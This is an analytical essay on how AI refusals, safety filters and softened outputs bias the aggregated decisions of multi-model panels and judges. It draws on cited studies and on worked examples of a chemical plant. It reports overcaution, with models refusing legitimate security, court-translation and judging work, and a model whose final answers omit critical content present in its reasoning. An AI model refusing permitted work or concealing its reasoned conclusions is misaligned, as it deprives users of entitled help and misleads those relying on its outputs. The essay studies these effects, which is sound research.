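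The models refused most often when the material was most alarming. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. When students said they were authorised, the models refused 21.8% of requests, against 11.6% when they didn't. This difference might have arisen because harder tasks prompted such statements, but when Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to leave the statement out, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

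Campbell and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict refusals from a numerical representation of the prompt. It reached an AUC of 0.827, meaning that it scored a random refused prompt above a random answered one about 83% of the time. This is consistent with refusal depending mainly on the prompt, but doesn't prove it. The prompt also shapes the answer, so refusals caused by the answer would be predictable from the prompt too.

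Some legitimate work involves grim material. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court, for example, uses small models on its own machines to draft translations and summaries, including of criminal rulings. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built 5,200 prompts from 100 passages of public rulings in four languages and ran each prompt three times on five open models. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries, while GPT-OSS 20B refused 7.0% and 14.7%. The other three almost never refused, though Gemma 4 attached a warning to 26.5% of its translations.

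Three judge models compared 648 candidate passages in pairs and ranked these 100 as the most severe. In summaries of all 648, Wuhrmann and colleagues found that refusals and warnings were rare outside the hundred or so most severe passages. The rates for these 100 therefore describe the worst material a court handles, and its ordinary work would produce far fewer refusals. Language again affected refusals when the content was the same. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German.

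For political questions, the refusal rate depends heavily on who made the model. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models made in China refused 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five models made elsewhere refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or different training data cannot fully explain it. Pan and Xu suspect government regulation, but note that their observational study does not establish the cause.

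A panel that mixes such models can become biased even when every subagent gets the same question. Suppose five of ten subagents run on DeepSeek and refuse 36% of the time, while the other five run on GPT-4o and never refuse. DeepSeek's share of the remaining outputs falls from 50% to about 39%. If the two models tend to give different answers about Taiwan, the average moves towards GPT-4o's answers unless the developer reweights by model.

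Subagents may also receive different background material. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political-opinion experiments with ten models in place of people. As in the originals, different groups of calls got different information about a policy before rating it. Seven of the ten models left more than a tenth of the answers missing in at least one condition, and the gaps were usually uneven across conditions. If a designer gives half of a panel the case for a policy and the other half the case against it, more answers could go missing from one half than from the other. Some of the gaps in the study may have had technical causes, though, because the reasoning models had trouble answering within 1,000 tokens and Pate and colleagues had to double their limit.

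### Gaps with other causes

Technical failures can leave large gaps in the data. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had five models each simulate 1,000 students answering a 44-item questionnaire on motivation and study habits. After cleaning, they had 984 usable simulated students from GPT-4o but 606 from Mistral Large. They link missing answers to output that exceeds the token limit and to calls that fail silently, and they avoided an 81-item version because it would have made both problems more common.

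Vogelsmeier and colleagues used only complete questionnaires for their main analyses, and they argue that this is justified for data from language models. Their argument is plausible for a survey about homework, which contains nothing to trigger a safety filter, but less so for hazard reviews, the longest of which may express the most concern.

The wording of the prompt can also create gaps. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, with and without "Unknown" as an extra option. Adding the option cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The extra option had little effect on multiple-choice questions. The models abstained almost as often when the option was "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown", and one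 model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

When Ling and colleagues asked the abandoned questions again without the extra option, the models got about 66% right. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered all along, but the questions were true-or-false, so a model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score the same. Accuracy on the full set was about 79%, so the models had abstained on harder questions than average. Overall, the wording caused much of the abstention, but uncertainty still influenced which questions went unanswered.

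These were abstentions, and an extra option may affect safety refusals differently. In a panel, every subagent would share the prompt containing the option, so the lost answers would be another case of input dependence. The developer could recover many of them by changing the form.

Chance accounts for some gaps as well. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation in their results to differences between repeats of an identical prompt. Larsen found more such variation at higher temperatures. Across five repeats at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of harmful requests got mixed treatment, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. (A little of this was noise in the judge that labelled the responses.)

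If refusal depends on the output, the effect must appear across repeated runs of the same prompt, where only the model's response varies. But a refused run doesn't show what the model would have answered. Repeating a prompt therefore can't distinguish a model that refuses at random from one that tends to refuse when it is about to report something alarming.

### Whether refusal depends on the answer

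To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what answers the refused runs would have produced. This is easy for some tasks, such as the one in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), where models only had to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the systems tested and changed over time without announcement. GPT-4.1, for example, began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025.

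Dai and colleagues know what each missing output would have contained, because it was the same as the input. This also means their design can't show whether refusals depend on what a subagent would have written. Every subagent would have written the same passage, so refusals could not remove some answers more often than others. The court translations have nearly the same limitation, because a faithful translation contains whatever the ruling contains.

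Output classifiers block text based on its content, but it is an open question whether the features that trigger a block tend to accompany a particular conclusion. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that moderation classifiers flag too much text mentioning transgender people, women and Central Americans, and that human reviewers would have kept 91.3% of what the classifiers flagged. On a panel assessing a discrimination complaint, a subagent that finds discrimination will probably name the group affected, while one that finds none may not mention any group, so a classifier like this would remove more of the findings in favour of the complaint. This is an inference from the paper's results on flagged text, and the size of the effect on panels is unknown.

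Three of the studies recover something like the missing answer when the model itself refuses. Ling and colleagues did this for abstentions by examining the models' reasoning. In the abstentions caused by the extra option, the reasoning had already reached the correct label 40.6% of the time and a wrong one 37.4% of the time, according to a separate classifier, so abstention removed right and wrong conclusions in nearly equal numbers. For a panel's vote, it would be more useful to compare lost "true" answers with lost "false" ones, since losing more of one kind would bias the count.

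Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used a similar method to study political censorship. They asked DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before its final answer, to comment on 646 topics drawn from articles censored in China. On 12 topics it returned nothing, not even reasoning. On another 72 (11%), the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the final answer contained none. Neither happened on 20 neutral topics, but this is weak evidence on its own. Even if the second kind of response were just as common on neutral topics, a set of 20 would contain none about one time in ten.

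Qiu and colleagues also fed the reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, to see what answer that reasoning would normally lead to. Compared with those answers, the actual answers left out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. Content was therefore removed because of what it said, and in a consistent direction. But because the comparison is between topics, it doesn't show that, of two runs on the same topic, the more critical one is more likely to lose its content. The 12 empty responses, the ones a panel would record as missing, contained no reasoning to examine.

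*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to recover refused answers. It asked ten open models which demographic group best fits various roles, a kind of question they often refuse, and altered the models' internal activations to make them refuse less. The recovered answers favoured some groups over others in every model.

One check by Himelstein and colleagues comes close to the comparison a panel's designer needs. On an existing test of social bias with the "can't tell" options removed, Llama 3.1 8B refused 69% of the time. After the alteration, it refused 37% of the time and its answers showed more extreme bias. This suggests that the answers it had withheld were more biased than those it had given, so a panel of such subagents would look more even-handed than its members are. Most people would be glad to lose these answers, but losing them still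 shifts the aggregate. However, the additional answers may have come from different questions. The alteration may also have changed the answers as well as releasing them, though the researchers ran several tests and found little sign that it had.

None of the three studies compares the conclusions of refused and completed runs of the same prompt, and nobody appears to have done this for a panel. A direct test would send one hazard file to a reasoning model several hundred times, record the conclusion each run reaches in its reasoning, and check whether runs with alarming conclusions refuse more often. Without such a test, it is plausible but unconfirmed that whether a single-step model refuses depends on the answer it would have given.

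The case is stronger for subagents that work in several steps, because what they find in one step becomes part of the prompt for the next. Suppose a company has nine subagents investigate a possible intrusion, all with the same instructions. Those that see only ordinary activity keep reading logs. Those that find a suspicious program ask the model to analyse it. At the rates that Campbell and colleagues measured, the model refuses 34.3% of the requests to analyse malware and none of those to read logs. Each refusal depends only on the input to that call, but the panel loses subagents that found something suspicious.

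If a subagent that refuses at this step loses its vote, votes to raise the alarm have a pass probability of 0.657, and votes that all is well have a pass probability of 1. In a large panel, this reverses any majority of less than about 60% for raising the alarm. The data are students' requests to older models, so the exact figures won't carry over to a panel of agents. However, the developer's program can log the step at which each subagent stopped, which helps because a subagent that stopped while analysing malware had evidently found something to analyse.

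## What aggregators do when an output is refused

A log of where each subagent stopped helps an engineer later, but it doesn't give the aggregator a score to average. When the filter blocks three of the chemical plant's ten reviews, the program has to handle the three missing scores before it can compare a mean with the threshold of 0.10. Almost every way of handling them amounts to guessing what the blocked reviews contained.

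Let f be the share of outputs that survive, and let c be the value the program counts for each missing one. The aggregate is then

aggregate = f · (mean of survivors) + (1 − f) · c

The full panel's mean has the same form, with the true mean of the missing outputs in place of c. Subtracting one from the other gives

aggregate − full mean = (1 − f) · (c − mean of missing outputs)

The quality of a rule therefore depends on its value of c. The three blocked estimates averaged 0.30, and the plant halts the change if c is at least 0.217.

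| Rule | Each blocked review counts as | Mean | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel, nothing blocked | 0.30 on average | 0.125 | Halt |
| Drop the blocked reviews | 0.05 | 0.05 | Go ahead |
| Count them as zero | 0 | 0.035 | Go ahead |
| Fill in equal probabilities | 0.5 | 0.185 | Halt |
| Fill in the reviewer's usual estimate | 0.08 | 0.059 | Go ahead |
| Ask a milder fallback model | 0.06 | 0.053 | Go ahead |
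| Treat any refusal as a veto | – | – | Halt |

(The usual estimate of 0.08 and the fallback model's 0.06 are invented, like the rest of the example.)

### Dropping the missing outputs

Dropping the blocked reviews involves an implicit guess about them, because it gives exactly the same result as filling each gap with the mean of the surviving reviews.

The Portuguese safety benchmark left out the two safety items that Claude, the judge, refused to score, and averaged the other four. This could have changed at least one ranking. The project's own model averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a competitor, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75, which is a lead of three points in total. The project's model would have come out ahead if it had scored two points higher than Tucano2-qwen on each of the unscored items. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that four items cannot separate the two models. Their larger test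 favoured their own model, which refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, while Tucano2-qwen refused 70.6%. However, that test measured how often a model refuses, whereas the judge scored how well it responds. The project's reports now print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals.

Judges differ in how often they leave such gaps. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether rewording an instruction changes a judge's verdict, giving 25 judge models 880 items, each under two wordings of the same instruction. For 250 of the items, the judge had to pick which of two passages from the COVID-19 literature better answered a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to give 24.7% of these verdicts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the other 23 judges refused none.

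Sonnet also often replied in a form that the program could not read. Its 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals (24.9%, slightly more than the rate the paper states) and 168 unreadable replies. A program that counted refusals as formatting errors would report that 41.7% of replies were badly formatted, but the rate among calls Sonnet did not refuse was 22.4%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues counted unreadable replies as disagreements between the two wordings, but dropped every pair that contained a refusal, because a judge that refuses has not contradicted itself. They did not treat refusal as a third verdict, because a judge that refused everything would then count as perfectly consistent.

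They acknowledge that dropping refusals can bias the comparison, because rewording an instruction can change which items the judge answers. If the new wording makes a judge refuse mostly difficult items, the items with a verdict under both wordings are mostly easy ones, on which the judge would have given the same verdict anyway. The judge then looks more consistent than it is. The same selection bias arises in a panel when a developer compares two prompts by averaging only the answers each one returns.

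To check how much refusals had affected their results, Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated the effect of rewording on only the 187 items that all three Claude judges had answered under both wordings. The estimates moved by less than 0.01. Using the same items makes the comparison between judges fairer, but it doesn't show how rewording affected the other 63. They also calculated worst-case bounds for the share of pairs on which Sonnet gave the same verdict under both wordings. Refusals left 130 pairs unknown, so that share could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746.

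Even at the upper bound, Sonnet's verdict changed on about a quarter of the pairs. This conclusion would be firm despite the refusals, but unreadable replies also count as changes, and they were 2.7 times as common in one arm of the comparison as in the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore decline to treat the result as evidence about wording. They describe the refused verdicts as not missing at random. They observed that refusal depends on the judge and can depend on the wording, but it remains unknown whether the refused verdicts would have favoured different passages.

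These judges worked alone. In a mixed panel, dropping missing judgments also gives more weight to the judges that refuse least, as with DeepSeek and GPT-4o. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) provide figures for this in *AFRIGUARD*, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, with English versions. They tested three models as judges of other models' responses to these prompts. The table gives the share of judgments that failed or that a safety mechanism blocked.

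| Judge | Unsafe, African languages | Unsafe, English | Safe, African languages | Safe, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.8% | 62.9% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.3% | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Azime and colleagues did not pool these judges' scores. If a developer pooled them and left out the missing ones, GPT-5.6 Sol would supply about a third of the scores on safe prompts, 43% on unsafe English prompts and 52% on unsafe prompts in African languages. Part of any difference between the English and African-language averages would then come from the different mix of judges. Giving each judge equal weight would remove that part only if the judgments Claude and Gemini completed resemble the ones they didn't.

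Dropping missing outputs is safest when they are few and spread evenly across groups. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, asked four models 100 forecasting questions with each of 38 prompts. They did not repeat refused queries and excluded the 419 missing forecasts out of 15,200. GPT-4o refused most often, at 4.32%, and Llama 3.1 405B least often, at 0.76%. These losses are small for a study meant to compare prompts.

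One exception is a prompt that told the models not to give a forecast if they believed they couldn't. It accounted for 38% of all refusals, and about 160 of its 400 forecasts are missing, though most of these are probably abstentions rather than refusals. Schoenegger and colleagues found that this prompt made no difference to accuracy compared with a plain one. They compared forecasts on the same question by the same model, so skipping hard questions doesn't by itself distort the result. But the comparison covers only the questions the models were willing to answer, and an instruction to abstain is supposed to matter most on the ones they skipped.

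### Filling in a number

A program can count a refusal as zero without anyone choosing this, for example by adding up the estimates it receives and dividing by the size of the full panel. Similarly, if halting always requires five votes from a panel of nine subagents, each missing vote has the same effect as a vote to proceed.

The effect of a zero depends on which way the scale runs. In the software company's panel, a zero for the blocked review brings the average risk score down to 12, and the company ships the release. If the reviewers had scored safety instead, with 100 as the safest, the four surviving scores would be 90, 85, 85 and 80. The same code would then give an average of 68, below the equivalent threshold of 75, and the company would hold the release.

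Tests of social bias have similarly counted a refusal as an unbiased answer. Himelstein and colleagues found bias in the answers behind such refusals, and argue that this scoring makes models look fairer than they are. Llama 3.1 8B refused 69% of the time on one test, so it would get a fairness score of at least 69% even if every answer it gave was biased.

The rule makes some sense for testing what a chatbot's users will see, since a refusal shows them no biased answer. It makes less sense for a subagent, because a panel that ranks job applicants still has to produce a ranking when some of its members refuse. A record of refusals also doesn't show how those members would rank applicants when they do answer.

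Azime and colleagues found that incoherent replies can be mistaken for safe behaviour too. Models often failed to help with unsafe requests in African languages only because their replies were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. A test that checks only whether the model helped would count these replies as safe, so the researchers had their judge put them in a separate category.

Filling in 0.5 for a missing answer strongly favours halting when the threshold is 0.10, even though 0.5 looks neutral for a yes-or-no question. The plant's other panel estimated the risk of new lighting at 0.02 on average. If a length limit cut off two of its replies, filling in 0.5 for each would raise the mean to 0.116 and halt the work. The value also depends on how many answers the form offers. If the form had offered five possible outcomes, including a serious accident, equal probabilities would assign 0.2 to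 a serious accident. Filling the three gaps with 0.2 would make the mean for the original change 0.095, and the plant would go ahead.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 12 models on 230 prediction-market events, replaces any unusable forecast with equal probabilities for all the outcomes. It then scores the result with the Brier score, a squared error for which lower is better. This suits a benchmark because every model is scored on the same questions and a good forecaster gains nothing by skipping the hard ones. However, a poor forecaster can gain by skipping questions. Equal probabilities on every question would score 0.771, and four of the 12 models scored worse than that without research tools, so they would have done better by returning no usable forecasts.

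The rule can also make a gain in reliability look like better judgment. When GPT-5.6 Sol carried a notebook from one forecast date to the next, its Brier score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, but its unusable reports also fell from 4.49% to 0.53%. Where it gave a usable forecast both with and without the notebook, the notebook made the score worse by 0.001. A filled-in forecast scores about 0.22 worse than the model's average, so reducing their share by 4 percentage points lowers the overall score by about 0.009, which roughly matches the 0.008 improvement. Ye and colleagues' figures cover unusable reports of all kinds, and each model is scored separately, so the filled-in values never enter a pooled forecast.

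In Douven (2026), *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 15 models forecast 254 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. The simple aggregators, such as the mean and the median, use whatever forecasts are available. The two learned aggregators, a small neural network and a logistic regression, need a forecast from every model, so Douven replaces each missing forecast with that model's average in the training data.

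This seems better than an arbitrary constant because it reflects how cautious the missing model tends to be. With a safety filter, though, the model's usual answer is based only on answers the filter let through. If the plant's three blocked reviewers had averaged 0.08 on past changes, the mean would be 0.059 and the plant would still go ahead, since their past estimates don't reflect whatever was unusual about this change. In Douven's panel, the rule made little difference because only 12 of 3,120 forecasts in the main dataset were missing by the end.

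### Letting a refusal decide

A plant could instead halt the change whenever any review is refused or blocked. This rule makes some sense in a hazard review, where a block is a warning sign, and in the example it gives the same decision as the full panel.

The drawback is false alarms, which become more frequent as the panel grows. In the cyber-defence competition described earlier, models refused 12.2% of legitimate requests. If each of ten subagents independently refused at that rate, at least one would refuse in 73% of decisions. The figure would be lower if the subagents tended to refuse the same requests. Anyone who could insert a suspicious-looking string into the documents could also halt the plant's work at will.

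Someone also has to decide in advance what the veto should lead to. For the plant, the cautious choice is to halt. But when a panel is deciding whether to warn customers about a security flaw, a rule that stops the action after any refusal would suppress the warning, and the most detailed reviews of the flaw might be the ones refused.

A less drastic rule counts each blocked output as a vote to halt. In the nine-agent panel that split 5–4 for halting, this restores the original result however many halt votes the filter removes. It also restores the plant's ten reviewers' 6–4 vote against halting, so under majority rule the plant would go ahead. The rule recovers the true count only if the filter never blocks a vote to proceed. If it blocks one in ten votes to proceed, a large panel will halt even when up to 55.6% of its members voted to proceed.

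Another option is to count "no answer" as a vote. Ali (2026) does this in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, a study of when adding a weaker model to a stronger one improves their joint answer. Missing and unreadable answers form one category that can win the vote but never counts as correct. Most of these came from reasoning that hit a length limit or investigations that ended without an answer, rather than from safety refusals.

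This would protect the nine-agent panel better if the filter blocked votes together than if it blocked them separately. If it removes all five halt votes at once, "no answer" beats "proceed" by 5 to 4, and the program can pass the decision to a person. If it blocks each halt vote separately with probability 0.4, "no answer" wins outright in only about 1% of decisions, and "proceed" usually wins, as it would if the program had dropped the missing votes.

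Ali's results don't show whether the rule is good. On 98 digital-forensics questions, where models often gave no answer, giving the weaker model 40% of the vote helped only 7 of 45 pairs. But the models were also inaccurate on these questions and differed widely in skill.

### Asking again

All of these rules leave the refused output missing. A program can instead rerun the subagent until an output passes the filter, and the resulting panel looks complete.

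Suppose a subagent reviews a chlorine tank. In half of its runs it describes the hazard in detail and estimates 0.30, and in the other half it writes a vaguer review and estimates 0.06, so its average over many runs is 0.18. A filter blocks 80% of the detailed reviews and none of the vague ones. If the program retries until a review passes, it accepts five vague reviews for every detailed one, and the average accepted estimate is 0.10. The average falls because the program discards most of the high estimates and tries again, even though the subagent hasn't changed.

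Retrying a blocked output causes the same selection as dropping it, but among one subagent's possible answers. It can distort the mean less, because the subagent stays in the panel. If the plant's three blocked reviewers each came back with 0.10, the mean would be 0.065, compared with 0.05 if the program had dropped them. But the program would then have ten complete reviews, and unless it logged the number of attempts, nobody would have a reason to suspect the result. Telling the subagent why its first review failed would probably push it further towards a vague one.

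Retrying introduces this bias only if milder answers to the same prompt pass more often, which is plausible for a classifier that reads the finished text but unconfirmed for a model's own refusals. If a model refuses at random, a second attempt gives an ordinary answer and retrying is a better remedy than any of the filling rules, but retrying achieves nothing if the model refuses every time. Azime and colleagues retried each blocked judgment up to three times to rule out technical errors, and Claude Fable 5 still failed to judge 70.8% of the unsafe African-language prompts, so most of those blocks must have been fairly stable.

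Douven recovered nearly all of the missing forecasts by changing the request. At first, Gemini Flash gave no readable probability on 88% of questions and Gemini Pro on 66%, but one follow-up asking for the right format recovered most of these forecasts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 22.6% of the questions, all of them politically sensitive, and a short, neutral message presenting the task as an academic exercise recovered most of those. Without that message, a panel that averaged the available forecasts would have lost one of its 15 members on many political questions. The effect on the average would have been small, since losing a forecast that differed from the others by 0.4 would shift it by less than 0.03.

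When a model refuses a prompt but answers a reworded version, its forecast may differ from the one it withheld. Schoenegger and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt affected how decisive forecasts were, with the average distance from 50% ranging from 11.9 to 19.9 percentage points. A developer who rewords a request after a refusal could therefore send the new wording to every subagent, so that they all answer the same question.

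### Asking another model

The program can also pass the refused request to a different model, as Anthropic's automatic retry does. This works if the substitute gives the same answer the original would have given. A fallback model that estimated 0.30 for each of the plant's three gaps would restore the full-panel mean exactly, while one that estimated 0.06 would bring the mean only to 0.053.

The effect of switching models depends on why the substitute's answer passes its filter. If the filter is less strict, the substitute may write the same detailed review and give the same high estimate. If the answer passes because the substitute is less capable and never finds the hazard, or because it writes in vaguer terms, switching models selects for mild answers just as retrying does. A developer can get some indication of which explanation applies by running both models on hazards that neither filter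 blocks and comparing their estimates.

Azime and colleagues made this kind of substitution for their whole study. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge partly because it almost never failed to return a judgment. Human reviewers then checked its work in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, and agreed with at least 87% of its labels in each language. The judge gave its highest scores to GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model. Luna may well have been the best, but Menezes and colleagues note that LLM judges are known to favor their own output, and this bias could extend to closely related models. A second judge from another company could have checked for this, but the two that Azime and colleagues tried had failed on many of the unsafe prompts.

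## When filtering makes decisions riskier, blander or better

In most of the examples so far, filtering made a company less careful. The companies were deciding whether to go ahead with something, and the filter removed reasons to stop. The same filter can have a different effect on decisions that use the outputs differently.

A filter makes an action more likely if it mainly removes outputs that count against the action, and less likely if it mainly removes outputs that favour it. The covariance between score and survival shows which way the mean score moves, but a higher score can count for or against an action. When the chemical plant's filter blocks high estimates of risk, the plant is more likely to go ahead with a change. If the plant also uses those estimates to decide whether to warn a nearby school, the same filter makes a warning less likely.

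When a panel is searching for ideas instead of judging one, a filter that removes the boldest proposals makes it choose a tamer one. In the student cyber-defence competition, for instance, models often refused requests about hardening a system, so a panel looking for defences might lose some of its strongest suggestions.

Both effects can occur in one system. Suppose the plant asks ten subagents for ways to raise a reactor's output, has a judge pick the most valuable proposal, and sends it to ten reviewer subagents. One filter blocks detailed text about reactive chemicals from all twenty subagents. It removes the proposals to change the catalyst, which have the highest potential value and the highest risk, and leaves the proposals to reschedule the pumps. It then removes the most detailed hazard reviews, so the plant considers safer changes but checks them less thoroughly.

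The filter could raise or lower the accident rate. Suppose a catalyst change causes an accident 10% of the time if nobody stops it, and a pump change 1% of the time. With the filter, the plant picks and approves a pump change, so the accident rate is 1%. Without the filter, it picks a catalyst change, and the full set of reviewers stops some of the dangerous ones. If they stop 80% of those, the rate without the filter is 2%, so the filter makes the plant safer. If they stop 95%, the rate without the filter is 0.5%, so the filter doubles it to 1%.

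### Losing the extremes

A filter can also change how far apart the surviving outputs are. Suppose outputs have scores that follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a filter removes every score above 1. This removes 16% of the outputs. The mean of the rest is

−φ(1) / Φ(1) = −0.242 / 0.841 = −0.29

where φ(1) is the height of the curve at 1 and Φ(1) is the share of the curve below 1. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the remaining scores is

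1 − 0.29 − 0.29² = 0.63

which is a fall of 37%. If the filter also removes every score below −1, the mean returns to 0 but the variance falls by 71%.

Now let a judge pick the highest-scoring of ten candidates, after the filter has acted.

| Filter removes | Share removed | Mean | Variance | Average best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1.54 |
| Scores above 1 | 16% | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
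| Scores above 1 or below −1 | 32% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

In the last row, a developer who checks the filter by comparing means would find no bias, even though the filter cuts the average value of the best of ten candidates by more than half. Generating more candidates hardly helps. Without a filter, the best of a hundred would average 2.51, but with either filter it can never exceed 1.

These figures assume that the filter removes proposals based on exactly the quality the judge is looking for, which no safety filter does. If the trait that triggers the filter has a correlation r with quality (and the two are jointly normal), removing the top 16% on that trait lowers mean quality by 0.29·r standard deviations and the variance by 37% times r². At r = 0.5, the mean falls by 0.14 standard deviations and the variance by only 9%. If r is zero, the filter removes a few candidates but doesn't change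 the distribution of quality. Nobody seems to have measured r for proposals that a safety filter blocks, and it must vary a lot between, say, marketing slogans and chemical engineering.

### False agreement

In the plant's panel, blocking the three highest estimates cut the standard deviation from 0.125 to 0.024. Suppose the plant calls in an engineer whenever the standard deviation is above 0.05, on the assumption that disagreement indicates a hard case. The full panel's estimates would trigger the call, but the remaining seven would not. The filter has both lowered the mean below the threshold for halting and prevented a review that might have caught the mistake.

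A vote can go wrong in the same way. The nine-agent panel split 5–4 in favour of halting. If the filter blocks all five halt votes, the record shows four votes to proceed and none against. A person reading that record would see a unanimous decision from a panel that was almost evenly divided.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system can miss when it relies on disagreement. Two simple classifiers, neither of them a language model, sorted 82,332 records of network traffic into four levels of severity. When the classifiers disagreed, the system took the more severe answer. The system still rated 1,793 records too low, and the classifiers had agreed on 90.6% of those.

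The 90.6% is a little misleading, because taking the more severe answer had already corrected most of the errors where the classifiers disagreed. The paper's totals imply that averaging the two classifiers' probabilities would have rated about 3,950 records too low, and that the classifiers agreed on about 41% of these. A check for disagreement would therefore still have missed about two-fifths of the dangerous errors.

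This happened because the classifiers made many of the same mistakes. Both were wrong on 13.4% of records, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. When McDonnell and colleagues used a larger version of one classifier, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point, but the two classifiers disagreed less often (13.8% of records, down from 15.3%) and the share of records rated too low rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. Replacing one classifier with a different kind improved results on the network data, where the two disagreed more, but worsened them on a set of hospital records, where they disagreed less.

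That study had no safety filter, so applying it to filtered panels is an inference. In the network system, when both classifiers missed a danger, nobody had spotted it. In the plant, three subagents had spotted the danger, but the filter deleted their reviews. The engineer gets no call in either case, but the plant's problem is easier to fix because the program can detect that three reviews are missing. It would call the engineer if it counted each block as a disagreement.

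As another remedy, McDonnell and colleagues send a case to a person when both classifiers call it normal without much confidence. With 6.8% of records going to review, the share rated too low fell to 1.70%, assuming the reviewers made no mistakes. This would not help the plant if its seven remaining subagents were confident in their low estimates.

### Answers that change without going missing

Softened outputs can shift a decision even when none are missing. This effect is separate from selection bias, and the two can add up.

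Suppose the plant's filter blocks only the estimate of 0.40, while the subagents that would have given 0.20 and 0.30 soften their reviews and give 0.10 each. Losing the 0.40 lowers the mean from 0.125 to 0.094, and the softening lowers it further to 0.061. The plant's log would show one missing review out of ten. Even if an engineer restored that review, the mean would be 0.095, and the plant would still go ahead.

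Some evidence suggests that models soften text much more often than they refuse to process it. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing slang, slurs and similar expressions, three times each, without asking it to tone anything down. It refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, or 0.3%. Ten linguists rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale of formal, informal, derogatory and taboo. Taboo sentences dropped by 1.7 levels on average and derogatory ones by 0.87. After paraphrasing, 15.6% of taboo sentences were still taboo.

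Some of this drop would occur even if the model changed nothing, because a sentence that a rater places at the top of a scale can only stay there or move down the next time. Formal sentences, at the bottom, moved up slightly for a similar reason. But the downward shift was much larger, and a statistical test confirmed the asymmetry. The more serious limitation for panels is that the linguists rated tone, and a hazard review can lose its swear words but keep its warning. Ferrara and colleagues did not measure whether "this valve will fail" becomes "this valve may need attention", which is the change that would matter to the plant.

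Deliberately rewriting text can also make it less useful. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports a 22.3% drop in usefulness when a safety system rewrote a model's text. When the system instead had agents revise their planned actions, the share of tasks they completed did not measurably change.

### Whether safety training makes models cautious

If softening affects judgments as well as tone, safety-trained subagents should prefer cautious choices. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) found a large effect of this kind in an early study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* They trained a small open model, Mistral, on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, then offered it 10 dollars and asked how much it would stake on an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. Over 100 tries, the original model staked 6.98 dollars on average and the retrained one 1.82. Even when the prompt told it to love risk,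 the retrained model staked the least of all the versions.

The gamble has no expected profit, so the cautious answer was not a mistake. In a more realistic test, the models used past returns to divide money between American shares and government bonds. Given returns from recessions, the original model put 43% into shares and the retrained one put in 4%. Given returns from outside recessions, they put in 54% and 35%.

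By contrast, the version trained only on the harmless examples staked exactly 5 dollars every time, while the original's stakes had a standard deviation of 3.40. Ten subagents built on the trained version would always agree, so checking them for disagreement would provide no information.

In another test, Ouyang and colleagues had the models read companies' earnings calls and predict, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether each company would spend more on investment. The average prediction was 0.124 for the original model and 0.001 for the retrained one. They interpret this as excessive caution, but their scale gives 0 both to "no change" and to "no information is provided", so a model that had stopped answering would also average close to zero.

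In the same study, among 30 models, those that more often declined to describe their attitude to risk also staked less. Each extra refusal out of 180 went with a stake about 1.2 cents lower, or about $1.20 lower per 100 refusals. If safety refusals followed the same pattern, dropping them from a mixed panel would remove cautious models more often and push the panel towards risk. They may well not, because many of the refusals in the study were models objecting that a language model has no attitude to risk.

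These findings all concern models from 2023 and 2024, and the main one comes from one small model with very little extra training. In contrast, *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found a strong tendency to take risks in both models it tested, Llama and OLMo, so not all safety-trained models are cautious.

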